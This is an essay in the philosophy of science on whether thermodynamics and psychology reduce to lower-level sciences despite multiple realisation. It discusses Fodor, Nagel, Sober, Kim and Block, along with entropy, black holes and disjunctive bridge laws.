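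The equation also shows what these systems have in common. If a large system is at 300 K, adding 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules to it multiplies the number of its possible microstates by about 2.7, whether it consists of helium, radiation or spins. Monetary exchanges have no comparable formula, but for temperature this one gives us grounds to reject the third premise of the multiple realisation argument, that only a disjunction of the realisers applies to exactly the right things.

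Fodor could reply that the number of microstates is a very abstract property. It depends on states the system could be in but isn't, and physicists need a different theory to count them for each kind of system. No formula about the positions and momenta of molecules covers the spins. This reply would be fair if the reducing theory were the mechanics of molecules, but it is statistical mechanics, and counting microstates is central to that theory. By Fodor's own test, a kind is whatever figures in a science's laws, and temperature in this general sense figures in many laws of statistical mechanics.

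### Which quantity is entropy?

This answer assumes that statistical mechanics has a single counterpart for entropy, but it has several. Boltzmann's entropy is a property of an individual system, because a gas is in one macrostate at any moment. Gibbs's entropy is a property of a probability distribution, which physicists often picture as an "ensemble", an imaginary collection of systems in different microstates. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) explain that the two have practically the same value for a large system in equilibrium but can differ outside equilibrium.

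When a gas rushes into an empty chamber, for example, its Boltzmann entropy rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin per mole. To find its Gibbs entropy, we give equal probability to every microstate with all the molecules in the original chamber, then use the laws of mechanics to work out how each microstate evolves. Every earlier microstate leads to exactly one later microstate, which has the same probability. The list of probabilities therefore stays the same, and so does the Gibbs entropy. Physicists get the expected increase by smoothing out the fine detail of the distribution, a step called coarse-graining.

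Goldstein and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann's quantity is the true counterpart of thermodynamic entropy, while Robertson (*In Search of the Holy Grail*, 2020) argues for Gibbs's. Frigg, in *Statistical mechanics, thermodynamics, and reduction*, thinks physicists' use of two frameworks would not matter if they were equivalent, but they aren't.

Boltzmann's approach has its own difficulties. Frigg points out that it depends on how we divide the possible states into cells, and that mechanics gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Boltzmann first divided the range of energies into equal intervals and got the wrong distribution of molecular speeds, then got the right one by dividing positions and momenta instead. Making all the cells smaller is harmless, within limits, because it adds the same constant to every entropy and so leaves the differences unchanged. The usual derivation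 also ignores forces between the particles, so strictly it applies only to ideal gases.

Fodor's objection concerned physically different systems, but entropy has more than one possible counterpart even in a single box of gas. Thermodynamics defines entropy only for equilibrium, where the candidates agree, and we can derive its laws for ideal gases using either of them. Having two candidates therefore threatens derivation less than it threatens the idea that bridge laws state identities. Thermodynamic entropy can't be identical to both quantities if they differ, and we couldn't determine which to choose by measuring systems in equilibrium.

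### A second law with exceptions

Neither Boltzmann's entropy nor Gibbs's obeys the second law in its strict form. For Boltzmann's, the clearest reason comes from an objection Josef Loschmidt raised in the 1870s. Newton's laws allow any motion to happen in reverse. Suppose a gas has spread from one half of a box to the whole of it, and every molecule's velocity is then exactly reversed. The molecules would retrace their paths and gather in the half they came from. Reversing the velocities doesn't change the number of microstates in a macrostate, so the entropy would fall by exactly as much as it had risen.

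Ernst Zermelo added another objection in 1896, based on a theorem of Henri Poincaré. An isolated mechanical system of the relevant kind will almost always return eventually to a state as close as we like to the one it started in. The gas must therefore go back into its half of the box, even if no one reverses the velocities. According to Frigg, Boltzmann estimated that a cubic centimetre of air would take a number of seconds written as 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros to return. The universe, by comparison, is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

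The number of particles greatly affects how often they all end up in the same half of a box. If ten particles were rearranged at random between the two halves once a second, we would find them all on the left about once every seventeen minutes. With a hundred particles, even at a billion rearrangements a second, we would wait about forty trillion years.

Frigg is right that these long waits don't answer Zermelo. The strict second law implies that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, but mechanics implies that it eventually will. Physicists can hope to derive only the weaker law that if a system's entropy is now far below its maximum, it will very probably be no lower at any later time.

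Deriving even this law takes more than Newton's laws and a count of microstates. Suppose a lukewarm cup of coffee is on the desk. If all the microstates compatible with its present condition are equally probable, it will almost certainly be cooler in five minutes. But because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, the same reasoning implies that the coffee was almost certainly cooler five minutes ago and has warmed up by a freak accident. To avoid this absurd conclusion, many physicists and philosophers assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The reduction of thermodynamics therefore also depends on a premise about the early universe.

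Craig Callender argues that reduction requires a statistical analogue of thermodynamic entropy, and that it is a mistake to demand an exact copy. He made this argument in *Reducing thermodynamics to statistical mechanics* (1999), where he described the search for a statistical quantity that never decreases as a search for the "holy grail". He restated it in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001).

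Callender first observes that textbooks often overstate the second law by claiming that the entropy of an isolated system rises steadily with time. But thermodynamics defines entropy only for equilibrium states, so the law relates the entropies of the equilibrium states before and after a change and implies nothing about entropy in between.

He then argues that no quantity fixed by the microstate of an individual gas could rise steadily anyway, because when the gas returns to almost the same microstate, the quantity must return to almost the same value. Many physicists have responded by defining entropy for ensembles, since some functions of a probability distribution can rise for ever. In Callender's view, such a function no longer tracks what it was supposed to explain. If an individual gas went back into half of its box, its thermodynamic entropy would fall, while the function of the ensemble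 would keep rising.

He prefers to keep Boltzmann's entropy and weaken the law, so that the entropy of an equilibrium state "does not decrease for very long observational time scales". This corrected law meets Schaffner's requirements well. Statistical mechanics explains why the strict law is false, and also why nobody has seen it fail in a cup of coffee, since a failure would take too long to occur. The weakened law also provides a reply to Feyerabend, who had concluded from the exceptions to the second law that nothing has a temperature in the old sense. If an analogue is enough for entropy, it is enough for temperature.

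Menon and Callender (2013), in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, give another example of an approximate law. In thermodynamics, doubling the size of a system doubles its entropy. In statistical mechanics this is never exactly true of a finite system, because particles near the boundary between two parts affect each other. But surface effects grow with the square of a box's length while volume grows with the cube, so the relative error shrinks as the box gets larger. Here too statistical mechanics explains why the thermodynamic rule works so well for objects big enough to hold.

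### Does temperature refute the multiple realisation objection?

In 1998 the new-wave philosopher John Bickle used temperature to answer what he considered the strongest version of Putnam and Fodor's objection, that different brain states can realise the same mental state in one person at different times. Bickle replied that the same is true of temperature. Indefinitely many combinations of molecular motions can give a gas the same mean kinetic energy, so temperature is "vastly multiply realizable" in the same gas at different times. Yet the reduction of temperature to kinetic energy is a textbook case, so he concluded that multiple realisation does not prevent reduction.

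Bickle's example refutes the view that a many-to-one relation is enough to block a reduction. But it is about the microstates of a single gas, which share a mechanical formula. It gives us no reason to think that all the brain states that realise one person's thirst share a neurological formula. Neuroscientists would have to find such a formula, and they might fail.

Menon and Callender make a similar argument that also covers physically different systems. They call temperature a "multiply realizable functional kind", meaning that something is a temperature because of the part it plays in thermal behaviour. If reduction excludes such kinds, they write, reducing thermodynamics "cannot even get off the ground". They compare thermal kinds with can openers. No molecular theory has a kind that corresponds to "can opener", but we don't infer that can openers are unreal, or that molecular theory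 leaves out something about how any particular one works. They suggest that explaining every individual case may be enough to explain the general pattern.

te Vrugt and colleagues think that this gets things the wrong way round. They set out Bickle's reasoning as an argument with two premises:

1. Thermodynamics is reducible to statistical mechanics.
2. If reduction does not allow for multiple realisability, then thermodynamics is not reducible to statistical mechanics.

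It follows that reduction does allow for multiple realisability. But someone who finds Putnam and Fodor convincing will accept the second premise and reject the first, so Bickle has assumed what he needed to prove. Te Vrugt and colleagues add that Bickle's own account of the reduction deals only with gases. As for Menon and Callender, if the reduction of thermodynamics can't get started, "then we have to live with it".

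They consider a good reply to this, that thermodynamics may be so clear an example of reduction that any definition excluding it would be a bad one. We would likewise reject a definition of "science" that included homeopathy and excluded physics, because we are surer of the examples than of any definition. They answer that thermodynamics isn't such a clear example, since many writers have doubted that it reduces. They are also more interested in whether thermodynamics is a *fundamental* theory, one that belongs to the smallest set of theories from which the rest follow. If we loosen "reduction" enough to include thermodynamics, they argue, then being reducible no longer shows that a theory is less fundamental.

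Citing textbooks can't settle whether the reduction has succeeded, but we can examine the derivations. For the gas, the laws follow from premises we can list. For radiation and spins, counting microstates gives the entropy, and 1/T = ∂S/∂E then gives the temperature. A critic may still deny that this amounts to reduction, perhaps because only a corrected form of the second law can be derived. That objection differs from Fodor's because it doesn't depend on multiple realisation.

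### Black holes

te Vrugt and colleagues have an example that would be much harder to deal with, because it involves a temperature with no microstates behind it. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, black holes obey laws that look remarkably like those of thermodynamics. A black hole's surface gravity, which measures the strength of gravity at its edge, is the same all over that edge, just as temperature is the same throughout a body in equilibrium. The area of the edge never decreases, just as entropy never does. Yet a black hole in this theory is a region of spacetime with no parts, and a few numbers describe it completely. If its surface gravity is really a temperature and its area really an entropy, then the entropy does not come from counting anything. The equation 1/T = ∂S/∂E would still hold, but S could no longer be k ln W.

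Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether that condition holds. On a widely held view, a black hole that obeyed only Einstein's theory would have a temperature of zero, because it would absorb all the radiation that reached it and emit none. Its resemblance to a thermodynamic system would then be purely formal. Quantum theory, however, implies that black holes emit faint radiation, as Stephen Hawking discovered. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the temperature of this radiation is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K. But once we take quantum theory into account, the entropy may well have a statistical explanation after all.

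The example therefore depends on an argument by the philosopher Erik Curiel, who thinks that non-quantum black holes have a temperature too. Such black holes can exchange energy through gravitational waves, and Curiel describes an ideal engine in which a black hole is one of the heat reservoirs and its surface gravity plays the role of temperature. Te Vrugt and colleagues say only what would follow if this argument were correct, without defending it.

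They also admit that actual black holes are probably quantum objects, in which case non-quantum black holes show only that temperature *could* exist without microstates. They think this possibility is enough, because Putnam's argument also used creatures that may not exist. Besides, physicists have no established quantum theory of gravity, so Einstein's theory is still the best-confirmed starting point.

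The comparison with Putnam's extraterrestrials is weak. A bridge law has to cover everything that the laws of nature allow, and as far as we know, they allow extraterrestrials that feel pain. If those laws are entirely quantum laws, they don't allow a black hole without quantum properties, so a bridge law for temperature need not cover one. The example would be a serious problem for the reduction of thermodynamics only if real black holes turned out to have a temperature but no microstates.

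## Do the links between theories have to be one-to-one?

Fodor required every bridge law to hold in both directions and to link one kind in a special science to one kind in physics. Nagel asked for less, because for links that are factual hypotheses he allows a state in the reducing theory to be a "sufficient (or necessary and sufficient) condition" for a state in the reduced theory. On this wording, physiologists could link a certain state of an octopus's nervous system to pain even if no mammal is ever in that state.

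Nagel repeats the point in a footnote about Kemeny and Oppenheim, who argued that connectability guarantees derivability if every missing term A has a counterpart B such that A applies if and only if B does. Nagel agrees about links of that form, but adds that a link may hold in one direction only, such as "If B, then A". In that case, he warns, we can't replace A with B in a law, so connecting the two vocabularies won't in general be enough to derive the law.

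In "Functionalism and Reductionism" (1979), Robert Richardson argued against Fodor that Nagel's kind of reduction allows one psychological state to have many physical realisers and one physical structure to have several functions. In a later paper, "How Not to Reduce a Functional Psychology", he wrote that people who think functional psychology is irreducible "have been seduced by an inadequate account of scientific reduction". He did not expect reduction to leave us with fewer concepts. Psychologists would still need the word "pain" after physiologists had explained the laws about pain.

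Richardson is right about what Nagel wrote. Whether it answers Fodor depends on the warning in the footnote.

### Which way the links must run

Suppose it is a law that every animal with a painful limb pulls the limb away, and suppose that only mammals and octopuses feel pain. Let P stand for having a painful limb and Q for pulling it away. A₁ and A₂ are the states of the nervous system that realise this pain in mammals and octopuses, and B₁ and B₂ are the muscle contractions that these states cause. The law "all P are Q" follows from these premises:

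- P → (A₁ or A₂)
- A₁ → B₁, and A₂ → B₂
- B₁ → Q, and B₂ → Q

Any animal with a painful limb is in A₁ or A₂. If it is in A₁, its muscles contract in the first way, and if it is in A₂, they contract in the second way. In both cases it pulls the limb away. A longer list of realisers would only add more cases.

The links for P and Q run in opposite directions. We need only sufficient conditions for Q, but we need a *necessary* condition for P, since every animal with a painful limb must be in one of the listed states. The derivation would still work if some animals in A₁ felt no pain, or if some animals could withdraw a limb without contracting any muscles.

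If we replace the first premise with A₁ → P and A₂ → P, the links for pain also give only sufficient conditions, and the premises don't entail the law. A bird's pain could consist in a third state, A₃, which doesn't affect its muscles. The bird would then have a painful limb and not move it, but all the premises would still be true, because none of them is about A₃. They entail only that animals in A₁ or A₂ pull the limb away.

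This is a problem for anyone who hopes to answer Fodor with sufficient conditions alone. Sober (1999) explains in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that multiple realisation implies that each realiser is sufficient for the higher-level property. Both sides therefore already accept the links from realisers to pain. The derivation needs a link from pain to its realisers, and Nagel's phrase doesn't mention conditions that are necessary but not sufficient.

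Many terms appear in the "if" part of some laws and the "then" part of others. For example, animals deprived of water become thirsty, and thirsty animals look for water. To derive the first law we need a sufficient condition for thirst, and to derive the second we need a necessary one, and these conditions can differ. Suppose that strong activity in a certain group of nerve cells always produces thirst, and that thirst never occurs without at least weak activity there. If deprivation always causes strong activity, and even weak activity makes an animal look for water, both laws follow. But we still wouldn't know which of the animals with weak activity are thirsty, so we would have no physical condition that matches thirst exactly.

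The difference between the two directions is easy to miss in Nagel's own example, because there the one-way link implies its reverse. Suppose we know only the one-way link that, for every value of E, a mole of gas whose molecules have total kinetic energy E has temperature 2E/3k. A mole at 300 K must have some energy, and any value other than about 3,740 joules would give it a different temperature. That energy is therefore necessary for the temperature as well as sufficient. The reverse link follows because a gas in equilibrium always has exactly one energy and one temperature, and we know which temperature goes with each energy. To derive the reverse link for pain in the same way, we would need to know, for every physical state an animal can be in, whether an animal in that state is in pain.

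Fodor demanded one-to-one links, which is more than the logic requires. Richardson's reply still needs a complete list of realisers for any term on the left-hand side of a law. Fodor grants that such a list exists if every particular event is physical, but he denies that a statement containing it can be a law.

### Can a law contain "or"?

Sober builds a derivation from premises that Fodor accepts as true:

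- If Aᵢ then Bᵢ (for each i from 1 to n).
- If A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ, then B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
- P if and only if A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ.
- Q if and only if B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
- Therefore, if P then Q.

On Fodor's view, only the statements in the first line are laws. To reduce a law, we have to explain why it is a law, not just why it is true, and he thinks this requires all the premises to be laws. Sober replies that if the premises hold in every case the laws of nature permit, the conclusion does too. He can't see why the word "or" should stop us from explaining why the conclusion is a law.

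We can also shorten this derivation by taking each realiser separately, as the argument about the painful limb did, without combining the physical laws into one law about A₁ or A₂. Fodor used the example of sunlight and friction to argue that joining two laws with "or" doesn't always produce a third. Even if he is right, the shorter derivation is unaffected, because its only disjunctive premise is the list of realisers for P.

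It isn't obvious that this list has to be a law either. When Hempel and Oppenheim described how physicists deduce Galileo's law from Newton's, the premises included the mass and radius of the earth, which are particular facts. Someone could deny that Galileo's law is strictly a law because it depends on facts about one planet, but the same reasoning would cast doubt on whether Gresham's law is a law, since economics depends on particular facts about one species on one planet.

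Sober doubts that laws have to avoid disjunction. The law that water at a certain pressure boils if the temperature is above 100 °C amounts to saying that it boils at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on. If the phrase "above 100 °C" makes this acceptable as a law, then using a single letter for "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ" could make the other statement acceptable too. Water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realisers of pain or money work in very different ways. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a statement from being a law.

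According to a note by Sober, Fodor later set a test for disjunctions in bridge laws, which he called being "independently certified". A disjunction passes only if the lower-level science has other laws that use it. Temperatures above 100 °C pass this test because they occur in many physical laws, and so does the general definition of temperature in terms of entropy and energy. The list of shells, coins and cheques fails because it does not occur in laws at its own level.

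The test separates the cases as most people would want, but it can give different results at different times. Boltzmann counted microstates to interpret the second law of thermodynamics, and physicists later found the same kind of count useful for radiation and for spins in a crystal. If they had required the count to pass the test first, they might have rejected a good bridge law because its lower-level term was new. If a list of realisers fails the test, physicists have no other use for it, but a derivation using the list isn't necessarily faulty.

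It is also hard to say what makes a law disjunctive. A sentence is disjunctive if it contains "or", but we can often state the same fact with or without that word. Sober illustrates this with "grue" and "bleen", two colours invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "grue" mean green before the year 2000 and blue afterwards, and let "bleen" mean the reverse. Then "every emerald is green" is equivalent to a sentence saying that emeralds are grue and it is before 2000, or they are bleen and it is after 2000. If a law is what a sentence expresses, the two sentences express the same law. Fodor can reply that he cares about kinds, not grammar, and that green is a kind while grue is not. But then his objection no longer depends on the word "or", and we need some other way to decide which classes are kinds.

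Fodor had warned that anyone who accepts disjunctive laws needs a new account of kinds. Sober concedes that he has none. But he compares the warning to Pascal's argument for believing in God, because it gives us a reason to wish that laws were never disjunctive without giving us any evidence that they never are.

The way observations support predictions is unlikely to give Fodor that evidence. Sober points out that any theory of evidence based on probability will treat "money" and "on the physical list" alike once we know that they apply to exactly the same things. If an archaeologist's evidence then makes it 90 per cent probable that some shells were money, it also makes it 90 per cent probable that they are on the list. Fodor does have a point about discovery, because a physicist who had studied shells and coins without the concept of money would have no reason to expect anything similar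 of cheques. But a reduction comes after economists have found the law, and it takes the match as one of its premises.

Some critics object that the list of realisers is open-ended. If they mean that no list could ever be complete, the third and fourth lines of Sober's derivation are false and the derivation fails. As Sober says, this is a separate objection, since a property can have several realisers without having endlessly many. If they mean only that we don't yet know all the realisers, the objection has no bearing on whether a reduction is possible in principle. The shorter derivation narrows the problem because it needs a complete list only for P. To derive Gresham's law this way, economists would need to list every possible form of bad money but not every possible way of hoarding silver.

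In another late argument, Fodor compares the claim that anything on the list of As is Q with the claim that anything on the list is P and all P are Q. The second is logically stronger, and he thinks we should prefer the strongest claim that fits the evidence, other things being equal. Sober answers that the two claims aren't rivals, and that preferring stronger claims would give us a reason to add irrelevant claims to well-supported ones. Even if we accept the stronger claim, we can still use lower-level laws to explain why all P are Q. Fodor's argument gives us a reason to keep believing in P, but Nagel's account doesn't require us to give up that belief.

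### Properties with shared powers

The philosopher Lenny Clapp defended disjunctive properties in 2001. *The Subset View of Realization*, which raises problems for the *subset view*, names him as one of its defenders. On this view, the causal powers of a higher-level property are some of the powers of each of its realisers.

Of the two ticket machines that illustrate functional states, one is made of cogs and the other of circuits, and each is waiting for its second coin. The cogs can jam and the circuits can overheat, but both machines can release a ticket when a coin arrives. If waiting for a second coin consists in having this shared power, then "is in the cog state or the circuit state" describes a real similarity between the machines. We can't say the same about friction and sunlight on green plants.

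However, shared powers are easy to find. A cactus and a hot stove can both make someone snatch a hand away, but "cactus or hot stove" is unlikely to be a useful scientific term. If sharing any power is enough to form a disjunctive property, there will be a great many such properties, and most will support few predictions.

It also matters whether the reducing theory can describe what the different realisers have in common. A gas, some radiation and a set of spins at 300 K all have the power to give heat to a body at 290 K, and statistical mechanics can describe what they share without listing them. We may be able to describe the power shared by the realisers of pain only by its effects on behaviour. The list of realisers would then still correspond to a real property, but physiologists would have no term of their own that shows why its members belong together.

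### Does the list explain anything?

Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, examines another attempt to show that disjunctive statements aren't laws. Suppose that pain can be the firing of c-fibres in humans and of q-fibres in some alien species. The "disjunctive move" is to link pain to "c-fibres firing or q-fibres firing". Jaworski points out that anyone who thinks mental states always have physical realisers, whatever happens in nature, must accept that some true two-way link of this form exists. The dispute is about whether it can serve as a bridge law. (Jaegwon Kim, once the most outspoken advocate of the move, later turned against it because of doubts about how evidence supports disjunctive statements.)

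Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith argued in 1991 that a statement joining alternative physical states with "or" can't be a law, because laws must explain and such statements don't. When Mary walks down the street, we explain her walk by saying that she wants an ice cream and thinks she can buy one there. If we say instead that she is in physical state P₁ or P₂ or P₃ and so on, and that anyone in one of these states will follow a certain path, we haven't told people what they wanted to know.

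Jaworski asks what makes the physical list so unsatisfying. He considers the statement that Mary is walking because certain neurons are in certain states and certain muscles are contracting at certain rates. It contains no "or", yet it is just as unsatisfying. He then considers an open-ended list of psychological alternatives. Mary may want an ice cream, or she may think that people are spying on her and want them to believe she likes ice cream, or she may want to see Pedro, who sells it. This list doesn't obviously fail as an explanation. Jaworski also recalls Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates complains about philosophers who would explain his sitting there by describing his bones and sinews. Their explanation contains no disjunction, and Socrates objects to it because it gives a physical answer to a question about reasons.

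If the lists seem unsatisfying as explanations because they use physical vocabulary, the argument proves too much, since it implies that no physical generalisation explains anything. Pereboom and Kornblith could make the narrower claim that physical lists don't explain particular psychological facts. But this would show only that the lists aren't psychological kinds. They might still be kinds of some other sort, which is all the disjunctive move requires.

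This seems right about Mary. Jaworski's other reply, that what counts as a relevant explanation depends on our interests, is less convincing. He imagines aliens who give us a physical theory that predicts everything our current theories do, and more, from fewer principles. He suggests that we might be content to know that its derivations work without intuitively grasping how. Likewise, nobody doubts that chemistry reduces to physics just because the quantum calculations are hard to follow.

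But a derivation that is hard to follow is different from one that explains nothing. If derivation alone could satisfy our interests, we would have no reason to keep Nagel's nonformal conditions, which exclude trivial derivations. Jaworski's chemistry example is stronger than the example of the aliens' gift, because quantum theory explains chemical bonds in many simple cases and gives us a reason to trust the harder calculations.

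### Correlation or identity?

Nagel's formal conditions don't require bridge laws to state that two properties are identical. Sheykh Rezaee (2007) makes the same point in *Intertheoretic reduction*. Jaworski notes that later philosophers commonly demanded either identities or two-way links, although Nagel had asked only for conditionals.

An identity would still add something to the explanation. Suppose astronomers thought the morning star and the evening star were two planets that were always the same distance from the sun. They would want to know why the distances matched. Once they learned that both are Venus, they would have no coincidence to explain. They could still ask for evidence that there is only one planet, but it would make no sense to ask why Venus is always as far from the sun as Venus is. In the same way, if the temperature of a gas is its molecular energy, nobody has to explain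 why the two vary together.

Multiple realisation makes these identities harder to establish. If pain were a single property identical to A₁ in mammals and to A₂ in octopuses, A₁ and A₂ would be identical to each other, and they aren't. We could identify pain with the disjunction of its realisers, but that requires a defence of disjunctive properties, such as Clapp's. We could look for a physical property that all the realisers share, as physicists did for temperature. Or we could conclude that there are several properties, such as pain in mammals and pain in octopuses, and give up on a single bridge law for pain.

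Jaworski suggests that successful derivations from two-way links give us grounds for "upgrading" the links to identities, though he acknowledges that other philosophers have criticised this step. The derivations alone can't establish identity, because a non-physical pain that always accompanied a physical state would allow the same derivations. The case for identity has to come from simplicity, or from something else we know about the two properties.

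Colin Klein defends Nagel's more permissive condition in *Reduction without reductionism* (2009). He thinks philosophers were wrong to abandon connectability as too liberal, and that their arguments damage at most Nagel's view that explanation is deduction. He also thinks the condition works well when the reducing theory needs a complex representation of the thing it has to explain. For example, no single term in the mechanics of spins corresponds to the temperature of a set of spins, but we can construct one from the number of spins pointing each way and the energy it takes to turn one over. A drawback of Klein's view is that we must judge the explanatory power of sciences as formulated at a particular time, much as Nagel dated his claims of reducibility.

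Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues similarly hold that some of the standard objections to Nagel disappear when examined carefully, and that the others raise real philosophical questions without refuting him. Both descriptions partly fit the objection from multiple realisation. The claim that derivation requires one-to-one links is false. But whether pain is the same thing as its physical basis is a substantive question, and people can disagree about it while accepting every step of the derivation.

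We may be able to explain a correlation without an identity. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) argues that functional definitions can let us deduce bridge laws. The ticket machine is a simpler example than the paper's main subject, the reduction of the geometry of space and time to the physics of matter and radiation. Suppose that "waiting for the second coin" just means being in a state in which a coin releases a ticket. An engineer can show from the arrangement of the cogs that a coin will release a ticket. It follows that the machine is waiting for its second coin, and we don't need any further explanation of why the cogs and the waiting go together. The same reasoning works for the circuits, even though neither arrangement is identical to the waiting.

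These deductions supply sufficient conditions. To derive a law about every machine waiting for its second coin, we would still need to know that there are no other kinds of machine, or to show that the law follows from the definition however the machine works. And the method applies to pain only if we can define pain by what it does. Anyone who thinks a creature could pull its limb away, groom the wound and avoid the place afterwards without feeling anything will want another link between the physiology and the pain.

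## Can a theory be reduced for one kind of system at a time?

If pain is one physical state in humans and a different one in octopuses, it can't be identical to both. But pain *in humans* could be identical to the human state, and pain *in octopuses* to the octopus state. Defenders of *local reduction* therefore look for a separate bridge law for each kind of creature instead of a single law for pain.

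David Lewis suggested this in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. According to an abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he replied to Putnam that a mental term may denote different brain states in different species, or even in different individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his lottery example. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03 and that it is 61 sound contradictory, but they are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week. In the same way, pain may have one physical basis per kind of creature.

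The lottery also helps explain why Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, calls mental states only "contingently identical" to neural states. On his theory, "pain" denotes whatever state does what common sense expects pain to do, much as "the winning number" denotes whatever number comes up. This week's winning number is 03, but it could have been 17.

Endicott names Robert Causey and Berent Enç (1983) among the other philosophers who took temperature as their model. On the usual version of their example, temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate about fixed positions, it is their mean *maximal* kinetic energy. It is something else in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, and something else again in a vacuum filled with radiation.

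Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Wherever classical mechanics is accurate, particles in equilibrium at the same temperature have the same mean kinetic energy, whether they are in a gas, a solid or a plasma. Solids do differ when quantum effects are large. The carbon atoms in a diamond at room temperature have more than twice the kinetic energy that the rule for gases implies, because atoms in such a stiff crystal would vibrate strongly even at absolute zero. Radiation and fixed spins are better examples for local reduction, because they contain no moving molecules.

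### Links that hold for one species

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, worked out what a local reduction requires. A local bridge law has the form

S → (M ↔ P)

where S is a species or a type of physical structure, M a mental state and P a physical state. It means that a member of S is in M if and only if it is in P. To derive the law that mammals with a painful limb pull it away, we need these premises:

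- In mammals, having a painful limb ↔ A₁.
- A₁ → B₁.
- In mammals, pulling the limb away ↔ B₁.

As before, A₁ is a state of the nervous system and B₁ is a muscle contraction. This derivation concerns only mammals, so finding that a bird's pain consists in some third state would not affect it.

Kim thinks we need links in both directions within each type of system. An engineer who wants to build a machine with a certain psychology must control both when each mental state occurs and when it does not. If a physical state were only sufficient for pain, the machine could also be in pain without being in that state.

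Even a single species may be too broad a category for reduction, because human brains differ and injury or learning can change the physical basis of a mental state within one person. Kim replies that neuroscientists would hardly look for results that apply to most people unless human brains were fairly similar. If human brains turned out not to be similar, he says, each person's psychology would still be reducible to that person's neurobiology.

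This second reply saves local reduction but makes it less interesting. Nagel wanted to explain laws, and a law that covers one person on one afternoon explains very little. Kim accepts that research on such narrow types might not be worth doing. The value of local reduction therefore depends on how much creatures of the same type have in common, which is an empirical question.

### Jade and pain

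Kim also argued that the multiple realisation objection undermines the independent psychology it was supposed to protect. His argument begins with jade, a name for two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" would be true if both minerals were green, but it isn't projectible as a law should be, because finding green jadeite gives us no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

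If we could always project a disjunctive predicate, evidence would be far too easy to get. Every piece of copper that conducts electricity is also an instance of "whatever is copper or wood conducts electricity". That generalisation implies that wood conducts, so if the pieces of copper confirmed it, we could get evidence that wood conducts by testing copper.

One objection is that we can split any kind in two. Every emerald is either African or not African, yet emeralds seem a good kind. Kim answers that the problem is a lack of resemblance, not the word "or". African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that matter for prediction, while jadeite and nephrite may not resemble each other enough.

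The jade example also depends on how people collected their samples. If half of all jade were nephrite and someone picked twenty pieces at random, the chance of getting no nephrite would be about one in a million. Twenty green pieces would then be good evidence about both minerals, even if nobody knew there were two. But we can't rely on the sample to draw conclusions about a mineral that we know it left out.

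Suppose psychologists have good evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Kim's Martians also feel pain, but their brains work in a completely different way. If the human regularity depends on how human brains work, as most of Kim's opponents accept, we shouldn't expect it to hold for Martians.

Fodor said that the list of physical realisers is too mixed to be a kind. Kim asks why pain isn't just as mixed, since by the laws of nature it occurs exactly when something on the list does. His opponents could say that pain is the higher-level property of being in *some* state with the right causes and effects. Kim replies that if only A₁, A₂ and A₃ qualify, being in some such state is just being in A₁ or A₂ or A₃.

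He supports this with an argument about causes:

1. Things belong to the same scientific kind in so far as they have similar causal powers.
2. A particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it.
3. The realisers of pain in different species have different causal powers.
4. So pains in different species do not belong to one scientific kind.

Anyone who denies the second premise must explain where the extra powers come from, and Kim thinks no serious physicalist could accept powers that appear from nowhere. The third premise is easier to question. Like the two ticket machines, realisers of pain can differ in many of their powers and still share the ones that interest psychologists. Kim's conclusion follows only if the differences matter more than what the realisers share.

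If Kim is right, we can have a science of human pain and a science of octopus pain, but a general psychology would only be a collection of such sciences. He says we can either identify pain itself with the disjunction of its realisers or say that we have a general *concept* of pain to which no single property corresponds. On the second option, people would still be in pain, just as tables exist even though there are no laws about tables as such.

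### Can a mixed kind still have laws?

In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock, an early critic, denied that Kim's constraints on materialism and on scientific classification rule out multiply realised kinds. Fodor replied in 1997. In a passage that Loewer quotes, he wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". He meant that whether such laws exist depends on what the world is like, so philosophers can't rule them out beforehand. He took the existence of the special sciences as evidence that physically different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale regularities.

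Gresham's law supports him better than pain does, because its instances include copper coins, paper notes and modern quarters. Evidence from such different forms of money is more like a random sample of jade than a sample of jadeite alone. It gives us some reason to expect the same behaviour from the next form of money, even before anyone has worked out the physical details.

Fodor also argued that jade is a poor comparison. Jade is a *closed* disjunction, because nothing could be jade unless it were one of the minerals that are jade in the actual world. The realisers of pain form an *open* disjunction, since a silicon creature could be in pain even if no such creature has ever existed. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, because if two minerals are too different for us to project from one to the other, we should be even less able to project across an open-ended collection of realisers.

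Block does reject Kim's general conclusion, but for a different reason. He points out that the laws of nature limit the ways to build something that does a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films but nothing with the structure of a teacup could really do so. He guesses that no thinking thing could consist entirely of liquid or gas. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also tend to produce similar results from different materials. The realisers of a mental state may therefore have more in common than either Fodor or Kim supposed.

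How far a finding about humans extends to other creatures then depends on the finding. Block gives the example of Second World War pilots in unpressurised aircraft, where pressure in their sinuses revived pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. This is probably a side effect of how human nerves work, so we shouldn't expect it in a creature with a different nervous system.

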